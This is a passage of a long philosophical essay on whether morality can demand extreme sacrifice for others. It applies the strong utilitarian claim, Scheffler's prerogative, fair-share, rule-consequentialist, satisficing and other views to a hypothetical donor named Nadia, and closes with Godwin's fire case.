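| $32,000 | $18,000 | 50 times | 6 |
| $49,640 | $360 | equal | 10 |

Many millions of people are extremely poor, so Nadia's gifts would barely change how much the next dollar could do for them, and she would reach the balance only when she was down to $360. Nobody could live on that in a rich country and keep a job, and without a job she would have nothing more to give. In practice she would stop when she had just enough to stay healthy and employed. Suppose she moves into a shared flat, sells the cello, stops saving and no longer visits her old friends, and finds that she can manage on $18,000. She then gives away $32,000 a year and saves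 about 250 children over a forty-year career.

Some economists think extra money loses its value faster than this, which would make the requirement harsher. Andreas Mogensen calculates in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020) that, on one such formula, someone who spends $36,000 a year could have to give up as much as half of it to spare a person living on $360 a year a loss of $3.60.

The claim also applies to Nadia's time. In *The Demandingness Objection* (2023), MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell accept that, by utilitarian standards, people should apparently use the hours they spend on social media to volunteer or to earn more money to donate. They add that a utilitarian has reasons to spend something on herself, because she could burn out and because a movement known for misery attracts few recruits. But they concede that most of us could still do more.

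By contrast, a pledge to give a tenth would cost Nadia $5,000 a year, only $1,000 more than she spends on clothes and gadgets she would hardly miss. She would keep the cello and the visits, save about one child a year, and fulfill her pledge. On the strong claim she would still be doing wrong, because her next dollar could do 125 times as much good for someone else as for her.

Nadia would have to give so much because so few other people give. If most people in rich countries gave a tenth, charities would use up the cheapest ways to save lives, and each further life would cost more. But she could not stop at a tenth until saving a child cost about $4.1 million. If she has $45,000 left and gives another $1,000, she loses about 0.03 on GiveWell's scale of moral weights, where saving a five-year-old counts for 134. The gift therefore does more good than she loses if it has a better than one-in-4,100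 chance of saving a child.

Governments can also increase what the claim demands of individuals by cutting aid. After unexpected aid cuts, GiveWell took about six weeks to investigate a grant that restarted a children's programme run by the charity ALIMA. Under the strong claim, people who are still willing to give must cover each such gap for as long as that is the best use of their money. Some philosophers think this is unfair and would limit each person's obligation to a fair share.

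### When future people count too

These calculations assume that the people Nadia could help are alive today. Mogensen thinks moral philosophers have mostly made the same assumption, and that it leads them to misjudge what utilitarianism requires.

If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people, each living for about a century, there will be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 10⁸, would then be worth 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million, a figure Mogensen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nadia's $5,000 saves one child through a malaria charity. If she spent it on preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, it would do as much good if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten quadrillion.

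The conclusion also follows if, as some philosophers think, we have no reason to create happy lives but strong reasons to prevent wretched ones. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, more than 30 billion of 10¹⁶ people would have it, so even slightly reducing that number would matter more than almost anything Nadia could do for the living.

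This makes the demand heavier. Nadia would have to give up her life, if necessary, for a barely perceptible reduction in the risk of extinction. A prerogative to favour herself would protect her only if it let her give her own life more weight than the lives of a hundred million others. The duty also changes, from helping the poor, where the argument about sacrifice began, to safeguarding the future.

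Some utilitarians, among them Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton, have blamed the theory's demands on the terrible state of the world. In a world without extreme poverty, they argue, it would leave people largely free to live as they like. Mogensen replies with a standard economic model in which everyone in a generation is equally well off. The share of output that each generation should save for later ones is roughly

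*s = (r − δ) ÷ (η × r),*

where r is the return on savings, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and η a measure of how fast extra money loses its value. With r at 4 per cent, δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, the answer is 97.5 per cent. A household on Nadia's income would live on $1,250. The model is crude, and critics say that it ignores improvements in productivity that would happen anyway, but a more realistic version still gave figures of up to 50 per cent.

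Other people's good behaviour also has the opposite effect when the aim is to protect the future. If others helped the poor, Nadia would have less to do. But if later generations can be trusted to look after the world, the future is worth more, and she has more reason to protect it. If they are going to wreck it anyway, she has little reason to give up the cello for its sake.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that Nadia can predictably affect the far future, which Mogensen leaves others to defend. GiveWell can trace $3,000 through a malaria programme step by step, but nobody can do that for a one-in-ten-quadrillion change in risk. If she has no idea whether her gift would raise or lower the risk, its expected value is zero and the malaria charity is the better choice. But if she has even a faint reason to think it would help, the future is so large that her gift's expected value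 exceeds the malaria charity's.

### Can comfortable people judge what is too much?

So the sacrifices are extreme even if only living people count. The remaining premise is that no true morality requires them. The philosopher Liam Murphy, whom Case quotes in *Rethinking Demandingness*, writes that demands of this kind "strike just about everyone as absurd".

David Sobel thinks the objection fails, but he gives a powerful example in its favour in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times, by Sobel's count, to lead out between 70 and 300 people. She had seizures, there was a reward for her capture, and she once came face to face with the man who had enslaved her. She died almost penniless. Yet she could probably have made one more journey, or rescued people who were easier to reach instead of returning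 to the area where her family lived. On the strong claim, she therefore acted wrongly. Sobel writes that a moral standard even Tubman fails to meet seems unsuitable for human beings.

Singer and Unger are unimpressed by appeals to what people find absurd. Singer puts more trust in general principles, and Unger thinks custom makes people excuse not giving. Shelly Kagan is also unimpressed, because he holds that an intuition can't support a philosophical position unless somebody can find a good rationale for it. The people who judge the sacrifice excessive are also mostly the ones who would have to make it, which raises suspicion about their motives. In *Defusing the demandingness objection*, Braddock (2013) examines what causes these intuitions and concludes that the causes are unreliable.

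MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell add that people's views about sacrifice are inconsistent. Many accept that morality can require people to give up their property or even their lives in wartime. A utilitarian will say that the stakes are as high in peacetime, because hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and that donating is a much smaller sacrifice than dying in a war.

This should make Nadia less confident that she may keep everything she now spends on herself. It casts much less doubt on the judgement that Tubman did no wrong by not making one more journey. The people she led to Canada had no comforts to protect, and it is hard to believe they would have blamed her. The wartime comparison is also imperfect, because most people think a conscript has done his duty when he comes home, whereas Nadia's duty would last as long as she could earn.

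Kagan has a better objection to the premise. He argues that ordinary morality already requires extreme sacrifices. A man may not kill his rich uncle, however much he would inherit. Someone who will die without a new kidney may not kidnap a stranger and take one of his. Hardly anyone thinks these rules are too demanding, though a person may die by following the second. So the premise is false as it stands, and a critic of the strong claim has to narrow it to say that morality never requires extreme sacrifices *to help other people*.

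### Joe's kidney

The narrower premise distinguishes a sacrifice made to help someone from an equal sacrifice made to avoid harming someone. No act consequentialist accepts that distinction as basic. Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) that every version of the objection assumes some distinction of this kind.

Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Critics say that consequentialism is too demanding because it requires Joe to give up a kidney. But Sally could complain that a morality that lets Joe refuse is too demanding on her, since she would die. Judged only by the size of the loss, her complaint is stronger. To dismiss it, a critic must think that the losses a morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer. Consequentialists deny this,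 so the critic has already rejected consequentialism before considering how much it requires of Joe.

The same is true of Nadia. Under the strong claim, she must give up $32,000 a year. If morality lets her keep the money, about six children a year die whom her donations would have saved.

One reply is that a "demand" means something a person has to do, and nobody is telling Sally to do anything. Sobel accepts that people can use the word that way, but a critic would then have to explain why demands in this narrow sense matter more than other losses. Otherwise the objection is like a complaint about a tax code that counts what people pay and ignores what they receive.

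Perhaps the strong claim asks too much because it applies all the time, and Joe and Nadia need an occasional weekend off from morality. Sobel answers that people without aid are hungry and ill at weekends too. Another suggestion is that morality should keep the largest loss to any one person as small as possible. That would explain why nobody has to die to cure a million strangers' headaches, but it doesn't help Joe, because Sally would lose more than he would.

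Sobel's argument shows that the size of the sacrifice can't be the basic fault in the strong claim, but it doesn't show that people are wrong about Tubman. His later article allows for a modest form of the objection, in which the sense that a theory is too demanding is a sign of some other fault, such as ignoring the difference between causing harm and allowing it. A critic could reasonably treat the judgement about Tubman as evidence that people have a special claim over their own lives, but would then need to explain what that claim is and why it outweighs Sally's.

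Mogensen offers the critic a different answer. Sobel assumes that when consequentialists take something from the rich, it goes to people like Sally. But if the far future matters most, a consequentialist would spend the money on improving it and leave Sally to die. Future people can't complain in her place, because almost anything that alters the distant future also alters who is born, so the people in a worse future would not have existed in the better one. Unless their lives are not worth living, Nadia's failure to act hasn't made them worse off. On this view, utilitarianism leaves both Nadia and today's poor worse off than rival theories do. Mogensen had been especially struck by the argument about losses like Sally's, and finds utilitarianism less plausible without it.

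Defenders can keep Sobel's reply if they doubt that anyone can steer the far future, but probably not if they accept the arithmetic about 10¹⁶ lives.

### Wrong without being blameworthy

Several recent utilitarians think the objection confuses doing wrong with deserving blame. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell hold that Nadia ideally ought to do whatever would best promote wellbeing, since that is what she has most moral reason to do. Whether to blame her for doing less is a separate question, which a utilitarian answers by considering the effects of blaming her. Blaming everyone who falls short would probably discourage people from trying, so it is better to praise those who start doing more good.

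In Tubman's case, this means she could have done more good, but it would be wrong to condemn her and right to admire her. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued along these lines. The reply works well if, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks, the objection is really about what people can reasonably demand of one another.

But it makes Tubman's innocence depend on the effects of criticizing her rather than on what she did. She wouldn't deserve blame even if criticizing her inspired thousands of people to work harder.

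The reply also weakens the strong claim. An obligation that nobody could rightly be blamed for breaking is hardly an obligation in the usual sense. If "wrong" means only "less good than something else she could have done", Nadia can agree that keeping the cello is wrong and go on playing it with a clear conscience. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell more or less accept this, noting that many utilitarians find it misleading to present their view as an account of obligation in the ordinary sense. Those utilitarians can answer the objection, but they no longer hold that our only *obligation* is to do the most good.

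### Is a tenth enough?

Effective altruists can also avoid the objection by asking for less. In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), MacAskill, Mogensen and Toby Ord defend the "very weak principle of sacrifice", the principle that most middle-class members of affluent countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. They count the top half of earners as middle class and exempt people with unusually high living costs, such as those with an expensive disability. They argue that the principle is so undemanding that the objection has no force against it. On their evidence, earning 10 per cent less lowers the average American's happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. If half of all Americans followed the principle, charities would receive an extra $612 billion a year.

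Berkey thinks that effective altruists need an unconditional duty of this kind, though perhaps a more demanding one.

In *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, Aloyo (2023) doubts that the sacrifice is very small for everyone the principle covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year and would have to give away $333 a month. Typical rent for a one-bedroom flat there was about $2,700 a month, and care for an infant cost about $15,000 a year. Together these come to $47,400 a year, more than the secretary takes home, so a parent in that job must already be living more cheaply than most. Aloyo also points out that losing money one already has can feel worse than never having had it, which a comparison between richer and poorer people doesn't capture. He thinks the required percentage should rise with people's means. His example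 shows that a flat tenth is a poor rule for people near the middle, but it is hardly an objection to asking a tenth of people with twice the secretary's income.

Giving away ten per cent of one's income has more or less become the benchmark for counting as an effective altruist, and Berg (2024) observes that it leaves people free to give to less effective causes afterwards. The benchmark works less well for careers. In *Increasing Demandingness in EA*, Kaufman, the engineer who left Google to work on pandemics, writes that people who gave a tenth used to be seen as doing their part. But he estimates that devoting a whole career to an important problem has about 300 times the impact of giving a tenth, which would make the tenth no longer look like enough. The movement therefore feels more demanding to many members, although those who always meant to work in it have found it easier because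 the pay has improved.

Notre-Dame in Paris reopened in December 2024 after a $760 million restoration. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who gives away a tenth of his income, calculated that the money could have saved 47,500 lives at $16,000 each. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, objected that such reasoning has no end. By the same logic, the essay argued, no one could justify eating three meals a day while others go hungry, or keeping two kidneys.

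Some defenders of effective altruism answered this complaint online by saying that many good deeds are supererogatory, meaning good but not required. In *Morality Is Still Demanding*, a contributor to the EA Forum objected that they gave no reason for this except that it got them out of the complaint, and wrote, "The universe made you no promise that morality would not be demanding." The writer argued that if a person concludes from her moral reasoning that she ought to give away her last dollar, she needs a further argument for giving less. The writer thought it had been strategically valuable for the movement's leaders to deny that morality asks so much, but worried that some members had believed them too readily, and recommended conceding the point "with grace". One reader asked whether this meant that the leaders had lied.

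It is fair to complain that people who simply assert that giving is optional offer no reasons, but reasons do exist. Davis tries to supply them by distinguishing what can justify a sacrifice from what can require one. Someone who is more certain of the judgement about Tubman than of any premise in the argument for giving down to the last dollar may also reasonably reject one of those premises, even before she knows which one is wrong.

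The suggestion that the leaders were hiding something doesn't fit the published record well. Ord argues in *Global Poverty and the Demands of Morality* that the strong demands of utilitarianism and of Singer's principle are correct. He is also one of the three philosophers who defend giving a tenth, and their principle includes the words "at least". Someone who thinks we owe much more can honestly ask people for a tenth as a start, as long as she doesn't tell them that is all they owe.

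## Can the duty to do good be limited on principle?

Anyone who thinks that Nadia owes strangers a lot, but not all her income above $18,000 a year, has to explain why the duty stops there. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan complained that most moral philosophers accept a permission to do less than the best "without even a word in its defense".

A good explanation of the limit also mustn't permit too much. Suppose morality requires only what a society needs to survive. Nadia could then keep her salary, but she could also ignore a dying man she could save without any sacrifice, since society would survive that too. Kagan thinks many popular arguments against consequentialism fail in this way. An explanation must also leave Nadia free to give more than she owes.

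According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, philosophers can limit the duty to do good either by weakening it or by keeping it and letting the agent's own sacrifices count against it. The best-known proposal, by Samuel Scheffler, takes the second approach.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, a book that first appeared in 1982, starts from the fact that people care about their own projects out of all proportion to the projects' impartial value. He considers letting everyone do as they like half the time and serve the general good the other half. But that would split each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", and nothing would restrain the egoist. Instead, he lets people give their own interests extra weight all the time. Kagan calls the weight M and restates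 the rule:

*A person may do S instead of a better act O if and only if the loss to others is no more than M × her own gain.*

If M is 1, Nadia's own interests get no extra weight, and the rule is the same as act consequentialism. The larger M is, the closer the rule comes to egoism. Nadia doesn't have to use the extra weight, so she may always do what is best for everyone, and any sacrifice she makes beyond what the rule requires is supererogatory.

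Suppose a person may give her own interests up to M times as much weight as a stranger's, and she can save some strangers only by dying. If every life is otherwise equal in value, then with M = 10 she may refuse to die for ten strangers but not for eleven, and with M = 1,000 she may refuse to die for a thousand.

The result is very different for money. On GiveWell's scale, doubling a person's spending for a year counts as 1 unit of good and saving a five-year-old's life counts as 134. If saving a child costs $5,000, each dollar does 134 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0268 units of good. If every doubling of spending matters equally, giving up a dollar makes Nadia about 1.44 ÷ c units worse off when she spends c dollars a year. She may stop giving once a dollar does no more than M times as much good as she loses by giving it, which happens when her spending falls to about 54 × M dollars a year.

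| M | Spending at which Nadia may stop giving | What she must give in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $540 | $32,000 |
| 100 | $5,400 | $32,000 |
| 500 | $27,000 | $23,000 |
| 1,000 | $54,000 | nothing |

The last column allows for the $18,000 that she needs to stay healthy and employed. Any M below about 330 therefore requires exactly as much of her as the strong claim did. With M = 1,000 she may keep her whole salary, but if Sophie took home $150,000 as a banker, she would have to give away about $96,000.

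So an M that seems generous when lives are at stake does nothing for an ordinary donor, and raising M enough to protect the donor makes it seem monstrous in life-or-death cases. If losing a finger is a five-hundredth as bad as dying, then with M = 1,000 Nadia may let two strangers die to save one of her fingers. Scheffler left open the size of M and whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require.

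Several philosophers would let M grow with the size of the loss, so that it might be 5 when Nadia would suffer a headache and 20 or 30 when she would lose her legs or her life. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* also drops Scheffler's fixed proportion, to answer another objection to his account. A variable M gives better answers about the headache and the legs. But it doesn't justify Nadia keeping her next $1,000, because giving it up is a small loss to her and does more than 800 times as much good for someone else.

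### Kagan's rich uncle

Kagan's main objection is that the rule depends only on how much other people lose, not on whether the agent causes the loss. Most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But an M large enough to allow that would also let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

Nadia's case confirms this. She would lose about 0.32 units by giving up $10,000 and gain about 0.26 by inheriting $10,000. With M = 1,000, these count as 320 and 260. Both are more than 134, so even if her uncle's life matters as much as a five-year-old's, she may let the stranger die and may also kill her uncle. With M = 10, she may do neither. If M is between about 420 and 510, she may keep her own money but may not kill her uncle for his, because an extra $10,000 is worth a little less to her than the $10,000 she already has. This range disappears if she would inherit $13,000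 instead.

In a reply he later added to the book, Scheffler points out that killing for money harms the killer in ways that keeping money doesn't. The killer risks fear, shame, a ruined character and prison, so hardly anyone would come out ahead. But as Scheffler sees, this reply puts a killer with no conscience and no risk of arrest in a better moral position than everyone else. He also observes that a world in which people routinely killed for gain would be far worse than one in which they failed to rescue strangers. But his rule assesses single acts, and no single murder would bring about that world.

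So he also offers a "no-harm" version, on which people may favour themselves only if they don't harm others in doing so. He started with this version in his doctoral thesis but dropped it, fearing that it would commit him to full constraints against harm. He came to think it needn't. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to help, which is a reason to forbid people to harm others for their own ends, but not a reason to forbid a harm that would have the best results overall.

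The no-harm version avoids the problem in the uncle example, but it makes the theory less simple. Scheffler concedes that some readers will still want a deeper reason for this version.

Kagan raises the same question about the prerogative as a whole. People do care more about their own projects, but he doesn't see why that should excuse them from doing the most good. A consequentialist can take account of it by including the pain of giving up a cherished project when comparing outcomes. Kagan suggests two better defences, though he isn't sure that either works. The first is that perhaps nobody could be moved to obey a requirement always to do the most good, so it can't be a genuine requirement. The second is that perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and can't exist unless people are sometimes free not to weigh everyone's interests equally.

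The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues instead that Nadia's body, time and money would be no more hers than anyone else's if she had to hand them over whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. This explains well why Joe may refuse to give Sally his kidney. It is less convincing about money, since Nadia could give away quite a lot of her salary and still control her life.

### Counting what a person has already given

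Nadia's problem is that after she saves one child, there is always another to save. Applying the same M to her whole life instead of to single gifts won't help, because if each of fifty gifts does more than ten times as much good as it costs her, all fifty together do too.

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), the philosopher Garrett Cullity distinguishes two ways of extending the argument from rescue, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out clearly. On an "iterative" approach, Nadia treats every threatened life as though it were the first. She compares $5,000 with a child's life, gives the money, and repeats the comparison until she is down to $18,000. On an "aggregative" approach, she counts what she has already given. By the sixth gift she is asking whether one more life justifies giving up $30,000 a year, along with the nicer flat, the cello and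 the visits to her friends. Cullity argues that the iterative approach leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand, and then rejects it.

His argument starts with the people Nadia would help. A life worth saving contains friendships, music and other things that don't do the most good. If it is wrong for Nadia to spend $1,000 on such things, it must be wrong for the people she helps to spend money on them too. But she can hardly have a duty to help people do wrong. So it isn't wrong for them to pursue these things, and it isn't wrong for her either.

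Richard Arneson replies that Cullity's argument confuses what is right with what is good. Pleasure is good for the person who has it, even if she ought to have done something else, and $1,000 brings more of it to a poor person than to Nadia. The reply seems correct. A donor who pays for malaria medicine can be glad that a child will grow up to enjoy music without first deciding whether the child will be entitled to enjoy it. Cullity's argument appeals most to people who already think that a decent life includes some freedom from having to promote the general good, and they may not need an argument that the duty to do good is limited.

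The resulting duty is still large. In his chapter *Requirement* (2004), Cullity concludes that only some personal spending is defensible, and describes his view as "not puritanical" but still demanding. In Nadia's budget, the $6,000 for the cello and her friends seems defensible, but the $4,000 for clothes and gadgets doesn't. If she could also give up half of the $15,000 she puts towards her flat and savings without losing anything central to her life, she would owe $11,500 a year. That is nearly a quarter of her income, and enough to save about two children.

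If past sacrifices counted toward a fixed cap, someone who had reached it could refuse to spend one more dollar to save a drowning child. The philosopher Theron Pummer avoids this problem by letting a person's permission to favour herself grow stronger as her sacrifices add up. Unlucky Lisa, whose bank account shrinks with every child she saves, could then at some point go to the theatre instead of saving another child, but she would always have to save a child when doing so would cost her almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that past failures to help may also increase what a person owes. A man who has spent forty years wrongly ignoring good opportunities to help may owe more at retirement than his generous neighbour.

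### Fair shares

Liam Murphy objects that consequentialism makes people who do their part also do the part of those who don't. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he therefore limits each person's duty to what she would have to do if everyone complied. He doesn't think the size of consequentialism's demands is the problem. As DiGiovanni (2012) explains in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, Murphy points out that any moral theory can require enormous sacrifices in bad enough circumstances. For example, a parent without health insurance may have to take the best-paid job available to pay for a sick child's treatment.

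Suppose that ending extreme poverty would cost $500 billion a year and that 500 million well-off people could share the bill equally. Nadia, one of those people, would owe $1,000 a year, no matter how few of the others paid.

"Fairness and Fair Shares" (Keith Horton 2011; not the Joe Horton of the collapsing building case) tests Murphy's rule with a case in which Jane and John come upon two drowning children. Each could save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane, having saved one child, has no duty to save the other. Few others will accept this. The same problem arises however small the sacrifice is. If two people could save a life for $10 each and one of them refuses, Murphy's rule doesn't require the other to spend $20.

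The rule is also harsh when no one else can share the burden. If only Nadia can save two drowning people, and saving them would kill her, her fair share is the whole task, so the rule requires her to give up her life.

Keith Horton tries to save the idea that we need only do our fair share by taking fairness more seriously than Murphy does. Murphy says that a duty to do more than one's share isn't unfair in the ordinary sense, because it treats everyone alike. Horton replies that a prison warden who promises prisoners extra rations for a month's extra work, then makes them work a second month, treats them all alike but is unfair to each of them. But unfairness comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. If John fails to save one of two children and Jane can save both with little loss to herself, her complaint against John matters far less than the second child's life. If doing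 John's part would ruin her, the complaint might be decisive.

This view is much better than Murphy's, but it makes the size of the sacrifice matter again, which Murphy had hoped to avoid. Nadia's resentment of people who give nothing becomes one more consideration in her favor, along with the cost to her.

### The best rules for nearly everyone

Brad Hooker argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best results if a large majority of people, say 90 per cent, internalised them. Internalising a rule means coming to accept it and be moved by it, so the effort needed to teach a rule counts against it. A rule that required people to die to save any two strangers would probably have poor results, because most people would ignore it or need an enormous amount of training to follow it. A rule against killing for gain would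 have very good results, so Hooker has an easier answer than Scheffler to the case of the rich uncle.

Some act consequentialists also advise people to live by simple rules, but they treat the rules only as a practical guide and still think that any act short of the best is wrong. In Hooker's view, the rules determine which acts are right.

It is hard to know how much the rules would limit giving. Suppose people would obey a giving rule 30 per cent of the time if it required half their income, and 80 per cent of the time if it required a tenth. The demanding rule would raise 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent of income and the gentler one 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. Hooker would have to choose the demanding rule unless the guilt and training that went with it outweighed the benefit of the extra giving.

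A more serious difficulty is that the ideal rules don't actually have 90 per cent acceptance. If they did, modest gifts might be enough to end extreme poverty, so the ideal rule might require only modest gifts. Nadia could then follow it and still let a child die whom she could easily have saved, because the rule is designed for a society with many more donors than ours. Jane's case shows the same weakness in Murphy's view. Hooker also has to explain why Nadia's actual obligations should be determined by what people would do in an imaginary society.

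### Enough good, or more and less good

Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is right if it does enough good. Michael Slote defended the idea in 1985. "Enough" can mean that the people concerned already have reasonably good lives, or that the agent has done a reasonable share, say two thirds, of the most good she could.

A rule that we must do at least two thirds of the good we could do is too harsh in some cases and too lax in others, because it leaves out how much the person acting would have to sacrifice. Suppose Nadia could save six people by dying, and that saving even four of them would require her death. The rule doesn't require her to save all six, but it does require her to save four, so she must die. Now suppose she could press one button to save four people or another to save six, with no sacrifice either way. The rule allows her to press the button that saves four.

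A satisficing rule based only on outcomes even lets people prevent good for no reason. Suppose a lifeboat is about to rescue six people, and Nadia can press a button that makes it leave two of them behind. If the rule requires saving only two thirds of them, she may press it. A satisficer can forbid this by adding that people must do better whenever they can do so without sacrifice. But then the limit on the duty depends on the agent's sacrifice, as it does for Scheffler.

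In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Alastair Norcross defends the scalar view, which only ranks acts as better or worse. *The Demandingness Objection* gives the example of an affluent person for whom donating 10 per cent is better than donating 1 per cent, which is better than donating nothing. On this view, if a donor has most reason to give away $32,000, no lower figure marks the point at which she starts to do wrong.

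The drawback is that a scalar consequentialist can't say that leaving the child in the pond to drown breaks a duty, which is what most people believe. She can say only that it is vastly worse than wading in, and that people should condemn anyone who does it. Norcross tries to make room for talk of right and wrong. In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan objects that the result looks like the kind of account that scalar consequentialists are supposed to reject, though he finds it hard to believe that Norcross made such an elementary mistake.

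Case argues that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is less demanding than the maximising kind. This is clearly true of satisficing in the example where Nadia must die for four people. Someone who badly wants to do what she has most reason to do will find the scalar view as hard to live by as the strong claim.

### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Pummer, whose argument about conditional obligations came up in the discussion of choosing a charity, develops a fuller theory in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). Sinclair explains its two basic terms in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*. A requiring reason tends to make an act obligatory, while a permitting reason can only make it permissible to do something else. For example, the harm of pushing a man to the ground is a requiring reason not to push him, but the need to save one's own life can be a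 strong enough permitting reason to do it anyway. Davis also distinguishes what can justify an act from what can require it, but thinks strangers' needs never require anything, whereas Pummer thinks they often do.

As an invented example of how the reasons interact, suppose Nadia's $4,000 could save either one child or three, each child gives her a requiring reason of strength 100, and the cost to her is a permitting reason of strength 350.

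- She may keep the money, because 350 is more than 300.
- She may also give it away. If the 350 were a requiring reason, giving would be wrong, but a permitting reason never makes generosity wrong.
- If she gives, she must save the three, because 300 is more than 100 and the cost is the same either way.

It is hard to explain in other ways how people can be free either to make a sacrifice for the general good or to decline it. Kagan found that Thomas Nagel couldn't explain the freedom to make the sacrifice, because Nagel treated people's reasons to pursue their own projects as simply outweighing the general good.

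Pummer argues that people in life-threatening poverty give us requiring reasons to help, just as the child in the pond does, and that these reasons add up. He tests this with cases like Unger's. In one, a hiker sees on her phone that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger behind a wall, and she can pay to move a bulldozer into its path by tapping a button. Pummer thinks it makes no difference whether the wall is ten feet or a thousand miles away, whether she can see the stranger screaming on live video, or whether other people could pay but won't. He accepts that the sacrifice involved, her autonomy and her special ties to people or causes give her permitting reasons not to help, and that these grow stronger as she gives more over her life. But he argues that they are too weak to defeat the requiring reasons in a significant range of real opportunities to donate or volunteer. He concludes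 that a significant proportion of us must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money on helping others, and that anyone who spends exactly 10 per cent must spend it in the most cost-effective way.

Pummer wants to reach this conclusion without relying on any controversial moral theory, but Sinclair doubts that he can. Someone who abandons the child in the pond has registered that the child is in danger, yet treats the child as hardly mattering. Sinclair calls this a failure of recognition, and suggests that there is a requiring reason to help only where not helping would normally be such a failure. Distance and vividness aren't decisive in themselves, but they affect whether a person has really taken in someone's plight. The hiker has taken it in even from a thousand miles away, so Pummer's cases don't settle what a typical donor owes.

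Sinclair compares the donor to a cyclist who passes a school with a faulty gate. For years she has warned the authorities that a child will get out and drown in the river beside the path. One day a child does, and she rides past without noticing. She hasn't done what the person at the pond does, who sees a child drowning and walks on, although she knew something like this would happen.

But the cyclist warned people for years, and most non-donors have done nothing similar. A closer parallel is a cyclist who knew about the gate, could have had it mended for a small sum, and kept the money. Many people would blame her even though she never saw the child. Sinclair could answer that she does wrong in a different way, and he allows that failing to donate may be a wrong of some other kind. He also accepts that inattention can itself be a fault, as when a parent doesn't check on a child in the bath.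 But he seems right that parents have a recognised duty to pay attention, and that anyone who thinks affluent people have a similar duty towards the distant poor needs an argument for it. Pummer's cases challenge people who give nothing, but his conclusion depends on a view about where requiring reasons come from.

### What each proposal would require of Nadia

Of the views discussed here, only scalar consequentialism rejects obligation, and it still ranks acts as the maximiser does. The others accept that we have obligations but deny that we must always do the most good. Some of them still maximise at one stage, Hooker when choosing rules and Pummer when deciding where a required tenth should go. The table applies each proposal to Nadia's $50,000 under the assumptions above.

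| Proposal | What it gives up | What Nadia must give each year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | nothing | $32,000 |
| Prerogative, M = 10 | strict impartiality | $32,000 |
| Prerogative, M = 1,000 | strict impartiality | nothing |
| Satisficing at two thirds | the duty to do the best | about $21,000 |
| Cumulative sacrifice | treating each life as the first | about $11,500 |
| Pummer's reasons | the duty to do the best at any cost | at least $5,000, and a tenth of her time |
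| Best rules | judging acts one by one | $5,000, if the best rule requires a tenth |
| Fair share | making up for other people | $1,000 |
| Scalar view | obligation | no set amount, but more is better |

If Nadia gave away 2.6 per cent of her income, as better-off Americans do, she would give $1,300. Most of the proposals that keep a duty to do good would have her give several times as much. The exceptions are the fair-share view, if ending poverty costs as little as $500 billion, and a prerogative so strong that it would also allow her to let a thousand people die to save herself.

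## May people put their family and friends first?

Most limits on the duty to do good protect the agent's own interests. Nadia may keep her cello, but she may also give it up. Family seems different. If a father feeds a stranger's child and leaves his own daughter hungry, most people think he has wronged her, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he gave up something of his own. He had a special obligation to her that only she could release him from, and the strong claim leaves no room for such obligations.

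### Godwin's fire

William Godwin, the English founder of philosophical anarchism, argued in 1793 that people may not put their family ahead of the greater good. His *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* imagines a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, just as Fénelon is conceiving his novel *Telemachus*. A rescuer can save either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, because the book will cure thousands of readers of error and vice, and those readers will go on to benefit others. He says that if he were the chambermaid, he should choose to die, and that if she were his wife or mother, he should still save Fénelon. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asks, that could change the answer?

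Godwin accepted the strong claim in full. He thought justice required him to do all the good he could, and that he held his money, talents and time in trust for mankind. He even thought it impossible to do anyone a favour, since whatever does the most good is already owed. He also rejected gratitude as a reason to prefer one person to another. If two men each prefer their own benefactor, he argued, they can't both be right, because nobody can be both better and worse than his neighbour.

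Godwin thought Fénelon's life was worth more partly because a man of higher faculties is capable of a more refined happiness, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality. But his argument about the benefit to thousands of readers doesn't need that assumption. Anyone who would save the mother has to explain why she should matter more to the rescuer than all those readers.

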